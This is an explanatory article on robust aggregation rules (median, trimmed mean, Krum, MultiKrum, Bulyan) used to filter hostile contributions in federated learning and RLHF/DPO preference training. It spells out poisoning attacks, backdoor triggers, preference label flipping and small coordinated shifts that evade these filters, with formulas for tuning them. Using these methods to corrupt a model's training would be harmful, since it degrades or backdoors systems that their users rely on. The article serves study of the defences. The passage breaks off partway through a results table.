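# Filtering untrusted training signals when the attacker knows the filter

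## How can a few contributors corrupt a trained model?

Byzantine-robust aggregation is the branch of machine learning that designs rules for combining training signals when some come from hostile sources. The sources, called contributors, may be phones that send updates to a shared model, people who mark one answer as better than another, or AI systems that do the marking in their place. There are n contributors, of which f are hostile. An aggregation rule turns all the contributions into the single update used for training, and a filter is any rule that removes, trims or downweights some of them in the process. The term "Byzantine" comes from distributed computing and describes a contributor that may send anything, by fault or by design, and may coordinate with others.

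### Gradients, training steps and federated learning

A model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and training searches for values that make the model's errors, measured by a loss function, small. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Each training step moves every parameter a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, and training repeats this step many times. Computing the gradient over all the data would be slow, so each step estimates it from a small random batch, a method called stochastic gradient descent.

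Large jobs split the work among machines. In the arrangement that Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, describe, a central server sends the current parameters x_t to n workers, each worker i returns a vector V_i (its estimate of the gradient), and the server computes

x_{t+1} = x_t − γ_t · F(V_1, …, V_n)

where γ_t sets the length of the step and F is the aggregation rule. In ordinary practice F is the average.

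Federated learning applies the same loop to devices that the server's operator does not own. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced it as a way to learn from the photos and typing on people's phones without copying them to a data centre. In each round, the server sends the current model to a random fraction of the devices. Each device trains the model further on its own data and returns the result. The server then averages the results, weighting each by the device's number of training examples. McMahan and colleagues added that the server does not need to know who sent which update, so devices could report through an anonymising network such as Tor. Keeping the data on the phone and hiding the sender protect users, but they also deprive the server of ways to check a contribution. The paper lists devices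 that "send corrupted updates" among the practical problems it leaves aside.

Google has used federated learning for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank for credit-risk prediction. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) surveyed such applications and found only one aggregation rule in use, averaging. Averaging remains the common choice where nobody expects an adversary, according to *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026).

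### Why averaging fails

Suppose ten contributors each report a gradient for a single parameter, and the reports are averaged. Nine contributors are honest and their reports add up to 18, so a tenth honest report near 2 would give an average of about 2. The tenth contributor is an attacker who wants an average of −5, which would move the parameter in the wrong direction and by a larger step. The attacker reports 10 × (−5) − 18 = −68, which makes the average exactly −5. The attacker doesn't need to know the honest sum precisely. With a guess of 20 instead of 18, the attacker would have reported −70 and the average would have been −5.2, because averaging also divides the error in the guess by ten.

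Blanchard and colleagues proved the general case in two lines. Take any rule that multiplies each report by a fixed non-zero weight λ_i and adds up the results, and let U be any vector the attacker likes. If the last contributor reports

V_n = (1/λ_n) · U − Σ_{i<n} (λ_i/λ_n) · V_i

then everyone else's reports cancel and the rule outputs U. So no fixed linear combination tolerates even one Byzantine contributor. Weighting devices by the size of their datasets does not help, since that too is a linear rule. The server could set the culprit's weight to zero, but it would first have to know who the culprit is. Any defence therefore has to let a report's influence depend on how it compares with something else, usually the other reports, and the same paper proposed the first such rule with a proof, Krum.

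Plain averaging held up better than the theorem might suggest when Shejwalkar and colleagues attacked it with what they considered realistic shares of compromised devices. With 0.1% of devices training on poisoned data, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 81.4% on FEMNIST, a handwriting benchmark, and from 86.6% to 85.1% on the image benchmark CIFAR10. This is compatible with the theorem, which assumes that the attacker takes part in every round and sees the other reports. If 0.01% of devices are compromised and the server draws 50 at a time, it will draw a compromised one in only about one round in 200. Yet even at that share, FEMNIST accuracy fell ten points, to 73.4%, when the attacker wrote its own updates instead of poisoning data.

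### Noise, poisoning and backdoors

Honest reports differ because each comes from a different random batch. Each misses the true gradient by some amount, but these errors point in all directions and largely cancel when the server averages many reports. Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training, and its errors do not cancel because the attacker chooses them to point the same way every round. Bad reports can also be unintentional. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), the conference version of a paper by Blanchard and colleagues, lists software bugs, network delays and biased local datasets as causes alongside attackers. When contributors hold systematically different data or views (heterogeneous data), an honest report may be far from the rest, and the wider this honest spread, the more easily a hostile report can pass for an honest one.

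Attackers also have different goals. An untargeted attack is meant to make the model worse on all inputs. A backdoor leaves the model working normally until a chosen trigger appears in the input. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), gives the example of BadNets, a 2017 attack in which the attackers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class they chose. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. Targeted poisoning is an intermediate kind of attack, meant to cause wrong answers on a few particular inputs without needing a trigger.

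NIST says that the usual performance metrics generally reveal untargeted attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues disagree when the drop in accuracy is small. An operator whose model reaches 80% when it could have reached 85% may assume that 80% is the best available, because it has no independent benchmark for its own users' data. Backdoors are even harder to detect from accuracy because they barely reduce it on ordinary inputs, though in federated learning most of them fade if the compromised devices stop taking part.

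### Poisoned data and manipulated updates

An attacker can feed bad data into an otherwise honest computation, or skip the computation and write the update itself. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) found that writing the update was much more effective against the robust rules of the time than data poisoning, which had limited success. But to write the update, an attacker has to break into the device's software, while a data poisoner only has to use the device. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore assume that a data poisoner can reach ten times as many devices.

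Raters and website users never send gradients, but poisoned data can sometimes do as much damage as a hand-written gradient. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) shows this for personalised federated learning, where each user has a local model tied to a shared one. The result assumes convex losses (bowl-shaped, with no false minima) and an algorithm that recovers a user's preferred model once the user has supplied enough consistent data. If a malicious gradient settles down over time, there is some local model that would have produced it honestly. The attacker uses that model to label a large number of examples and submits them as its own data. The algorithm learns the model behind the labels, and the shared model ends up as close as the attacker likes to where the malicious gradient would have driven it. Such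 an attacker is also harder to accuse, since it can hand over its whole dataset and show that it did every computation correctly.

The proof does not cover neural networks, because their losses are not convex. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, started with a malicious gradient and searched for data points that would produce it. In a worst-case setting, poisoned points making up as little as 1% of the data reduced a network to random guessing. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, cite this line of work as a reason to care about robust aggregation even where no machines exchange gradients, including in large language models.

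### Feedback as a training signal

Developers shape a language model's behaviour largely with preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt and a label marking the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a reward model on many such pairs to score the preferred answer higher, then trains the language model to write answers that score well. A corrupted label here affects the language model indirectly, through every score the reward model later gives.

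Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. For one pair, with prompt s and answers a and a′, the loss is

−log σ(o · β · h), where h = log[π(a|s)/μ(a|s)] − log[π(a′|s)/μ(a′|s)]

The label o is +1 if the rater preferred a and −1 if they preferred a′. π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and μ is the probability under a frozen reference model. β is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. h measures how far training has moved the model towards a and away from a′, and the loss is small when this movement matches the label.

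Each preference pair adds one term to the total loss and therefore one vector to the gradient. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, calculated how the gradient changes when an attacker flips a pair's label. They used a simplified model in which each answer has a fixed list of features and the parameters are weights on those features. If Δψ is the difference between the two answers' features, the pair's gradient is −o·β·σ(−oβh)·Δψ with the original label and +o·β·σ(oβh)·Δψ with the flipped one. The two σ terms add up to 1, so the flip shifts the gradient by exactly o·β·Δψ, whatever the model's current parameters. A similar identity holds for a reward model that is linear in its features. In a real neural network, the shift changes during training, so it is harder for the attacker to calculate.

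Ordinary training adds these vectors up with equal weight, which is a linear rule of the kind Blanchard and colleagues showed to be defenceless. A single label still can't take full control of the result, because it has only two possible values. With features of length at most 1, one flip moves the summed gradient by at most 2β, whereas a hostile phone can report −68 or −68 million. The preference attacker therefore has to flip many labels and choose which pairs to target, and Yang and colleagues show that the number of flips needed grows at least in proportion to the gradient the attacker has to cancel. Since the attack depends on many flips and one rater may supply thousands of labels, it usually makes sense to count raters or accounts as the contributors.

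Many developers now replace some of the raters with a judge model, an AI system that rates or compares outputs. Its verdicts enter training by the same routes as human ratings. But if one judge labels the whole dataset, there is only one contributor (n = 1), so a filter that compares contributors cannot work.

### Why to assume that the attacker knows the filter

Cryptographers long ago stopped relying on secret designs, and their reasoning applies to an operator that hopes to gain some safety by keeping its filter secret. Kerckhoffs's principle, which the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883, holds that a cipher should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Security engineers call the same rule open design, and NIST's *Guide to General Server Security* includes it among its basic principles. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 formulation,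 which Shostack + Friends Blog (2005) reproduces, adds the practical reason that nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret.

An attacker can learn about a training filter in several ways. Fang and colleagues point out that a service provider may publish its aggregation rule to win users' trust. There are also few candidate filters, and most are in the open literature. An attacker can also probe the filter during federated training, because the server sends the updated model back to its devices and a contributor that takes part repeatedly can look for traces of what it sent earlier. NIST reports that recent attacks on finished classifiers that answer queries typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to find an input that evades the classifier, but this figure does not carry over to training filters, which do not answer queries in that way.

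The analogy with ciphers is imperfect because most aggregation rules have nothing like a cipher's key, which is small, secret and easy to replace. The closest equivalents are the honest contributions, any random choices the server makes, and trusted reference data, a small clean dataset the trainer keeps for checking contributions. How much of this the attacker can see or guess therefore matters as much as whether the attacker knows the rule.

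### What defines an attacker

How dangerous an attacker is depends on its share of the contributors, how much it knows about the filter and the honest contributions, and how many attempts it gets.

Theoretical work usually allows any share f/n of hostile contributors below one half, since a hostile majority can pass itself off as the honest one. Experiments on untargeted attacks commonly used 20% to 50%. Shejwalkar and colleagues objected that a quarter of Gboard's roughly one billion installations would be 250 million phones. They put the realistic ceiling at 0.1% for poisoned data and 0.01% for manipulated updates, citing among other costs about $25 for each device an attacker buys. The objection is strong for phones, but it depends on the number of contributors, since one hostile rater in a pool of 50 hired raters is 2% of the pool.

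*XFED* (2026) distinguishes agnostic attacks, which do not depend on which filter is in use, from adaptive attacks, which target a particular filter. Papers also differ in how much they assume the attacker knows about honest contributions. Blanchard and colleagues let the attacker see every other report before sending its own. *ProDiGy* (2025), a defence paper, keeps that assumption and lets attackers collude. Fang and colleagues consider such full knowledge unrealistic when data is spread across strangers' devices, but use it to estimate the worst case. Their weaker attacker sees only the devices it controls, but can run the honest computation on them to infer roughly what the others will report. Full knowledge can be a natural assumption for preference data. For example, Yang and colleagues' attacker can see every pair in a fixed dataset when choosing which preferences to flip.

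An attacker may poison its data once, before training begins, or it may return every round and adjust to what it sees. The effect of poisoning the data once may soon fade. The known cases outside the laboratory involve repeated attacks. Users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within 24 hours of its release on Twitter in 2016, and at about the same time attackers sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's spam filter in their favour. NIST notes that both systems kept learning from whatever the public sent them after release.

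## What do robust aggregation rules do, and what do they guarantee?

Robust aggregation rules compare the reports with one another, unlike averaging. Some compare one parameter at a time, while others measure the distance between whole reports.

### Median and trimmed mean

To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the n values that contributors report for each parameter and keeps the middle one, or the average of the two middle ones if n is even. To compute the trimmed mean, it drops the f lowest and f highest values for each parameter and averages the remaining n − 2f. Both rules need f to be below n/2.

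Suppose eight honest contributors report 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0, and two attackers send −100 each. The mean of all ten reports is −19.2. The median is 0.95, and so is the trimmed mean that drops the two lowest and two highest values. Trimming removes both of the attackers' values, but it also removes two honest reports, 1.1 and 1.2, so the result is slightly below 1.0.

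If the attackers send 0.8 instead, the median and the trimmed mean are still 0.95. Once a hostile value is as low as the lowest honest one, lowering it further doesn't change either result. But the plain mean is now 0.96, which is closer to the honest average than 0.95 is. The robust rules reduce the damage but don't eliminate it, and against a restrained attacker they can do slightly worse than averaging.

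The limit holds whatever values the attacker sends. If a hostile value survives the trimming, the server has dropped f values below it and f above it. At most f − 1 of those dropped values are hostile, so each dropped group contains at least one honest value. Every surviving hostile value therefore lies between two honest ones.

This argument fails if there are more attackers than the server allowed for. If a third attacker also sends −100, the trimmed mean that cuts two values from each end drops to about −13.5. The median only moves to 0.9, because it doesn't need an estimate of f. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2019) describes f as a contract between the designer of a rule and its user. The guarantee covers up to f hostile contributors, and the user has to choose f separately.

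### Geometric median

Handling each parameter separately can produce an update that no contributor would have chosen. Suppose three honest contributors report (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). In each position, two of the three values are 0, so the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0) and the model does not change.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports, where each report is a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. For the three reports above, it is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the same as the average. It has no general formula, so the server starts from a guess and improves it step by step, usually by taking weighted averages in which reports nearer the current guess count for more.

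The geometric median is robust because it minimises the sum of plain distances. Minimising the sum of squared distances would give the ordinary mean, on which a report has more pull the farther away it is. With plain distances, every report pulls equally hard regardless of its distance, so a hostile minority cannot drag the result arbitrarily far. The geometric median also needs f below n/2. For a single parameter it is the same as the median, so it gives 0.95 in the ten-report example if the server takes the midpoint when n is even.

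### Krum and MultiKrum

Blanchard and colleagues looked for a rule that picks one of the submitted reports. Two attackers working together can defeat a rule that picks the report with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. One sends a huge vector that drags the average of all reports far from the honest ones. The other sends that average, which always has the smallest sum. Finding the n − f reports that lie closest together is more robust, but the server would have to check every subset of that size, about 10 billion of them for n = 50 and f = 10.

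Krum scores each report by summing its squared distances to only the n − f − 2 closest other reports. The report with the lowest score becomes the update. The server computes on the order of n² distances.

The proof depends on the neighbourhood's size. Each report has f + 1 others outside its neighbourhood, and if the report is honest, at least one of those must be honest too. Any hostile report in an honest report's neighbourhood is therefore no farther away than some honest report. A hostile report can be selected only if its score is at least as low as every honest report's, so it must also be close to honest reports.

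In the ten-report example, Krum scores each report by summing the squared distances to its six nearest neighbours, then selects the report with the lowest score. When the attackers send −100, their reports score around 51,000, and Krum selects one of the two honest reports of 1.0, which score 0.08. When the attackers send 0.8, the reports of 0.9 gain close neighbours and score 0.05, which is lower than the score of the reports of 1.0. MultiKrum averages the m reports with the lowest scores.

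| Rule | Two attackers send −100 | Two attackers send 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −19.2 | 0.96 |
| Median | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| MultiKrum (m = 8) | 1.0 | 0.91 |

Krum recovers the honest average exactly against the crude attack and has the largest error of the five against the restrained one.

Blanchard and colleagues proved that, under three conditions, Krum's expected output points less than 90 degrees away from the true gradient, so a small enough step lowers the loss on average. The conditions are that n is above 2f + 2, that honest reports are independent draws from one distribution centred on the true gradient, and that the gradient is large compared with the noise. For n = 50 and f = 10, their formula requires the true gradient to be about 20 times as long as the typical error of an honest report. Larger batches reduce that error, but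 only with the square root of the batch size, so cutting it 20-fold takes 400 times as many examples. Near a minimum the gradient shrinks and the third condition eventually fails, so the theorem guarantees only that training reaches a region where the loss is almost flat.

Krum also wastes most of the honest work, because it uses one report and discards the rest. MultiKrum averages several reports, which keeps more of that work and reduces the noise. Blanchard and colleagues sketched a proof for a version that runs Krum repeatedly, removing the winner each time. They left the proof open for the version described here, which needs less computation because it computes the scores only once. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault later proved that this version satisfies the same angle condition for m up to n − f − 2.

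### A large change hidden in one coordinate

Krum's proof limits the distance between the chosen report and the honest ones, but in a model with many parameters, a report within that limit can still change one parameter by a large amount. Suppose a model has a million parameters and honest values for each typically vary by 0.01. Across all the parameters, these differences put two honest reports about 14 apart. Suppose an attacker copies the honest average in every position except one, where it adds 10. Its report also lies about 14 from each honest report, so Krum's distance test doesn't separate it from them, even though the altered value is off by 1,000 times the normal variation. In general, with d parameters, the attacker can shift one of them by about √d times the normal variation.

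*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) presents a simple attack based on this principle and reports that it was highly effective on CIFAR10 and on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. The attack does not contradict Krum's theorem, because training may still converge. But a neural network's loss has many points where the gradient is zero, and an attacker who can change one parameter by a large amount can steer the model to one where it performs poorly.

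The same paper introduced Bulyan, which adds a check on individual parameters. *FedGraM* (2025), a paper on a newer defence, describes its two steps. The server first applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly, each time moving the selected report to a separate set, until the set holds n − 2f reports. Then, for each parameter, the server finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values closest to it. In the example above, a value that is off by 10 lies far from the median, so the server leaves it out of the average. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that the attacker's remaining leeway shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the model grows.

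Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 reports to tolerate f attackers. *A Little Is Enough* (2019), an attack paper by Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, explains that this leaves enough reports for every run of the first step and an honest majority in the second. With two attackers, Bulyan needs 11 reports, one more than in the ten-report example. With 50 contributors, it tolerates at most 11 attackers, while Krum tolerates 23 and the median 24. With ten attackers, it averages only ten of the 50 values for each parameter.

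El-Mhamdi and colleagues (2019) argue that a rule without this extra protection can be enough against attackers with computing power similar to the server's. They estimate that finding the most harmful report that still passes would take about 10²⁰ operations per training step for 100 contributors and a billion parameters. This is weak reassurance, since an attacker doesn't need the most harmful report and can instead use the one-coordinate change, which requires little more than an estimate of the honest average.

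### A common measure of robustness

These early guarantees are hard to compare. They also assume that honest reports all come from the same distribution. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg noted in 2019 that every defence of the time made this assumption. It does not hold when the reports come from phones whose owners type different things.

*Fixing by Mixing* (2023), by Allouah and colleagues, introduced a condition that makes no assumption about where honest reports come from. A rule F has robustness coefficient κ if, for every list of reports x_1, …, x_n and every set S of n − f of them,

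‖F(x_1, …, x_n) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) · Σ_{i∈S} ‖x_i − x̄_S‖²

Here S stands for the set of honest contributors, and x̄_S is the average of their reports. The inequality has to hold for every possible S because the server does not know who is honest. The left side is the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average, and the right side is κ times the spread of the honest reports.

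In the ten-report example, the honest spread is 0.015. The median misses the honest average by 0.05, so its squared error is 0.0025, which is 0.17 times the honest spread. Krum misses by 0.1 against the restrained attack, so its squared error is 0.01, or 0.67 times the spread. κ must be at least as large as this ratio for every possible set of reports, so these examples show only that κ is at least 0.17 for the median and 0.67 for Krum when n = 10 and f = 2. Averaging has no finite κ, because a single attacker can make the ratio arbitrarily large.

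Allouah and colleagues proved that κ is at least f/(n − 2f), so no rule can have κ = 0 once f is at least 1. A small case shows why. Suppose 40 of 50 contributors report 0, the other ten report 1, and the server allows for ten attackers. If the ten who reported 1 are the attackers, the honest spread is zero, so any rule with a finite κ has to return exactly 0. But those ten may be honest, and ten of the 40 may be the attackers. The server sees the same 50 numbers, so the rule still returns 0. The honest average is now 0.25 and the honest spread is 0.1875, so the squared error is 0.0625, one third of the spread.

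The lower bound of one third is f/(n − 2f) for n = 50 and f = 10. If f rises to 24, the bound rises to 12. Taking square roots to get distances, the unavoidable worst-case error rises from about 0.6 to about 3.5 times the typical honest deviation. A rule therefore "tolerates any minority" only in the sense that its error stays finite.

A small κ does not rule out a large change to one parameter. In the million-parameter example, the honest spread is 100, so a rule with κ = 0.33 may have a squared error of 33. All of that error could fall on one parameter, which would then be off by 5.8, or 580 times the normal variation. Coordinate-wise rules avoid this because their error satisfies the inequality for each parameter separately. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) notes that κ obscures the effect of model size, and that other methods achieve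 errors that do not grow with the number of parameters.

### New bounds for Krum and MultiKrum

A rule that satisfies the inequality with κ = 8 also satisfies it with κ = 80, so a published κ may depend more on the proof than on the rule. Bareilles and colleagues therefore define κ* as the smallest κ for which a given rule satisfies the inequality. κ* is hard to find exactly, but a proof can give an upper bound, and an example where the rule performs badly can give a lower bound.

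The earlier upper bound for Krum was 6(n − f)/(n − 2f), or 8.0 for n = 50 and f = 10. Bareilles and colleagues lowered the factor of 6 to about 5.83. They also found a case where Krum's error exceeds the universal lower bound. Suppose 24 honest contributors report 1, 16 honest ones report 0, and ten attackers also report 0. Zeros then outnumber ones 26 to 24, so Krum returns 0, although the honest average is 0.6. The squared error is 1.5 times the honest spread. The median would also return 0.

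The proven upper bound for MultiKrum falls as m grows and is lowest at m = n − f. When attackers are rare, the bound starts to fall once m passes about 17% of n. In one bad case for MultiKrum, ten honest reports are −1, 30 honest reports are 0, and ten hostile reports are just below 1. The hostile reports are slightly closer to 0 than the honest reports of −1 are, so MultiKrum with m = 40 drops those ten honest reports and keeps all the hostile ones. It returns about 0.25, while the honest average is −0.25.

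| Rule | Proven range of κ* for n = 50 and f = 10 |
|---|---|
| Any rule | at least 0.33 |
| Krum | 1.5 to 7.8 |
| MultiKrum (m = 40) | 1.3 to 4.4 |
| Geometric median | 0.33 to 7.1 |

The upper figure for the geometric median comes from a formula that Gaucher and colleagues list. Because the ranges overlap, the theorems do not prove that MultiKrum is more robust than Krum, but Bareilles and colleagues cite several experiments where it was. They describe their result as the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, which is true under the κ definition, since the 2019 proof used the older angle condition. The new proof also allows any f below n/2, using a neighbourhood one report larger than the original.

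Bareilles and colleagues leave κ* open for the geometric median, the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median. The known upper bounds differ when attackers are rare. The trimmed mean's bound goes to zero as f/n does, but the geometric median's never goes below 4. Krum's coefficient cannot go to zero, because Krum outputs a single report, which generally differs from the average even when everyone is honest.

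### Why heterogeneous data leaves an error

A bound on one round's update does not determine the final result of training. If honest contributors differ only because of random noise, larger batches make their reports more similar, which reduces the error the bound permits. Using more data does not remove systematic differences between contributors, so some of the permitted error remains.

Suppose 40 honest contributors train a single parameter x. The best value is 0 for 30 of them and 1 for the other ten, and each one's loss is half the squared distance from its best value. The average honest loss is lowest at x = 0.25, where 30 gradients of 0.25 cancel ten of −0.75. Now ten attackers join and copy the majority's reports. The server receives 40 reports of 0.25 and ten of −0.75 and uses the median, 0.25, so the model moves away from the honest optimum. It settles at x = 0, where the median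 report is zero. More training will not bring it back, and larger batches will not help because the reports contain no noise.

Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, analysed this effect for any rule with a given κ. They assume that the variance between honest contributors' true gradients is at most G² + B²‖∇L‖², where ∇L is the gradient of the average honest loss. G² measures the disagreement that remains when ∇L is zero, and B² measures how much the disagreement can grow with the gradient. With σ² for the noise from random batches and Δ for the initial excess loss, they bound the average of ‖∇L‖² over T rounds by a constant times

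(Δ + σ²)/((1 − κB²)√T) + κσ²/(1 − κB²) + κG²/(1 − κB²)

The first term goes to zero as training continues. The other two do not depend on T, so they form an error floor. If each contributor sends a running average of its gradients (momentum), the noise term κσ² disappears from the floor but the heterogeneity term κG² remains. The bound also holds only if κB² is below 1, so a server with more varied contributors needs a more accurate rule.

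Ruan and colleagues then proved that these bounds are tight, up to constant factors. For any κ, they construct a training problem and a rule for which the error settles at the predicted level. So κ alone can't guarantee a lower error, though a particular rule may do better than its κ suggests.

A separate result, which Gaucher and colleagues take from earlier work by Allouah and colleagues, applies to every distributed algorithm. For some training problems, the final ‖∇L‖² is at least

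(G²/4) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f)

and no useful guarantee is possible at all once f/n exceeds 1/(2 + B²). The usual limit of one half therefore holds only when B² = 0. With B² = 1 the limit is a third, and with B² = 8 it is a tenth. Gaucher and colleagues show that ordinary gradient descent with a good aggregation rule already gets within a constant factor of the minimum error when the share of attackers is small enough. A cleverer training algorithm can save rounds of communication, but it can't do much about the floor. Li, Liu and Yi (2026), in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication*, describe the extreme case, in which honest data may differ without limit and the server cannot distinguish honest contributors from hostile ones.

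Robust rules can be less accurate than plain averaging even when nobody attacks. Ruan and colleagues cite a proof that a rule protecting against f attackers can have a squared error as high as f/(n − f) times the spread when all n contributors are honest, which is a quarter of the spread for n = 50 and f = 10. They also trained a small network on MNIST with 17 honest contributors, using Krum, the trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median. When the contributors held very different data, there was a noticeable gap between these rules and plain averaging, with or without momentum. When the data was similar but each batch had only one example, momentum brought the robust rules close to averaging. In further tests with 4 of the 17 contributors hostile and data that was both varied and noisy, momentum helped against all three attacks, but a gap remained. A larger network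 on CIFAR10 showed the same pattern.

### What the theorems do not promise

For neural networks, these theorems bound the gradient, but a small gradient does not imply a good model, because training can stall where the loss is flat but high. Ruan and colleagues also bound the loss, but only by also assuming the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which means the gradient can be small only where the loss is close to its minimum. Even with that assumption, none of the theorems guarantees a particular accuracy.

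The guarantees also concern the average honest contributor. In its bad case, MultiKrum discards a quarter of the honest contributors, ten in all, because their reports are unusual, and the result still satisfies the theorem. If those ten are the only speakers of some language, the model may work badly for them while the average error stays within the bound.

The theorems also do not rule out backdoors. They concern the loss on honest contributors' data, which normally does not contain the attacker's trigger, so a model with a backdoor can still satisfy them. The inequality limits the size of the error in each update but not its direction, so an attacker could choose the direction to install a backdoor gradually.

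## How did small, coordinated deviations defeat the rules?

The error that a robust rule permits grows with the spread of the honest reports, and two attack papers from 2019 showed how much harm attackers could do within that error. Until then, designers had pictured a hostile report as one far from the rest. In *A Little Is Enough*, all the attackers send the same report, shifted slightly from the honest average in every parameter. In *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019), the attackers send a vector pointing opposite to the honest average, with its length chosen to suit the rule.

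### A shift that stays within the honest range

In the attack described in *A Little Is Enough*, each device under the attacker's control first trains on its own data as instructed. For every parameter j, the attacker computes the mean μ_j and standard deviation σ_j of the results. If all contributors draw their data from one distribution, these are reasonable estimates of the mean and standard deviation across all contributors, so the attacker doesn't have to see any other reports. Each device the attacker controls then sends μ_j + z·σ_j for each parameter. The attacker wants the largest z that will still get past the filter.

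With 50 contributors, 24 of them hostile, a majority is 26. The attackers are two short, so they need two honest contributors who happen to report values even further out than theirs. The hostile value then sits in the middle of the sorted list and becomes the median. Since there are 26 honest contributors, 24 of them, or 92.3%, should lie below the hostile value. On a bell curve (the normal distribution, which the attack assumes for honest values) this point is about 1.43 standard deviations above the mean. In general, z is the largest number for which

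Φ(z) < (n − f − s)/(n − f), with s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations, s is the number of honest contributors the attackers still need, and the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down.

The first version of *A Little Is Enough* divided by all 50 contributors, which gives 48/50 = 0.96, and printed z = 1.75. This is a mistake, because only the 26 honest values follow the bell curve. A conference reviewer found the line unclear and guessed that it was meant to be the formula above. The mistake changes the attack less than one might expect. Two or more honest values lie further out than the attackers' value for about 60% of the parameters at z = 1.43, and for about 28% at z = 1.75. For the other parameters, the median still lands at or next to the highest honest values, which are far from the mean.

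The attackers could beat the plain median without keeping their deviations small. If they sent 24 enormous values, the two highest honest values would end up in the middle of the list, on average about 1.8 standard deviations above the honest mean. Small deviations help against rules that measure how far a report lies from the others.

A shift of one standard deviation can reverse an update, even though individual honest reports often miss by that much. Suppose a parameter's true gradient is 0.01 and honest reports of it have a standard deviation of 0.05. The average of 26 honest reports typically misses by about 0.01, in a direction that varies from round to round. A hostile shift of −0.05 that gets through the filter turns the update into −0.04 every round. The attack shifts every parameter in the same direction, regardless of which way honest training would have moved it.

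### Why Krum prefers the hostile report

Krum selects the report with the closest neighbours. In a large model, no honest report is close to the honest average, because each one deviates a little in every parameter and these deviations add up across a million parameters. In the earlier million-parameter example, the attacker changed a single parameter by 10, which Bulyan would catch. Spread evenly, the same total deviation is only 0.01 per parameter, or one standard deviation, so no single value looks odd. The hostile report is still about as far from each honest report as the honest reports are from one another, but it is at distance zero from its own copies.

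Attackers who all send the same report improve its chances under Krum, which selects the report with the lowest total squared distance to its nearest neighbours. If the squared distance from the honest average to a typical honest report is one unit, two honest reports are 2 units apart, and a hostile report with shift z is 1 + z² units from an honest one. With 50 contributors and ten attackers, Krum adds up the distances to the 38 nearest neighbours, so an honest report scores about 76. A hostile report with z = 1 has nine copies at distance zero and 29 honest neighbours at 2 units, so it scores 58 and Krum selects it. Even a lone attacker can be selected by using a smaller shift. With z = 0.5, its report scores 47.5, against about 75 for the honest ones. *A Little Is Enough* also notes that one malicious report is enough against Krum because Krum only ever uses one.

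Bulyan's first step runs Krum repeatedly, so it lets the hostile reports in, and it also raises their share. With 51 contributors and 12 attackers, it selects 27 reports. If these include all 12 hostile ones, the hostile share rises from 24% to 44%. In the second step, the attackers control the median of any parameter for which two of the 15 selected honest values lie beyond theirs. Bulyan then averages the three values nearest that median, all of which are hostile.

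The trimmed mean does somewhat better because it averages more values. The version tested keeps the n − 2f values nearest the median, instead of cutting f from each end. With 51 contributors, 12 of them attackers, it keeps 27 values. At most 12 of these can be hostile, so the honest values dilute the shift.

### What happened to accuracy

*A Little Is Enough* first tests how much damage a given shift does when there is no filter and all the contributors shift every parameter. The models were a small network with about 80,000 parameters for MNIST and a seven-layer image network with about a million for CIFAR10. The percentages below are the model's best accuracy at any point in training, because the server tested the model every round and kept the best version.

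| Shift by all contributors | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 89.0% | 28.4% |
| 1 standard deviation | 82.4% | 20.9% |
| 1.5 standard deviations | 77.8% | 17.5% |

CIFAR10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. The attack does more damage on CIFAR10 than on MNIST because the task is harder and honest contributors disagree more. The attackers measure their shift in standard deviations, so more disagreement lets them make a larger change.

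In the main CIFAR10 comparison, 20% of the contributors were hostile and shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. The paper reports drops in accuracy as percentages, which must be relative to the starting accuracy, since a model with 59.6% accuracy can't lose 66 percentage points.

| Aggregation rule | Relative fall in accuracy | Accuracy this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 28% | 43% |
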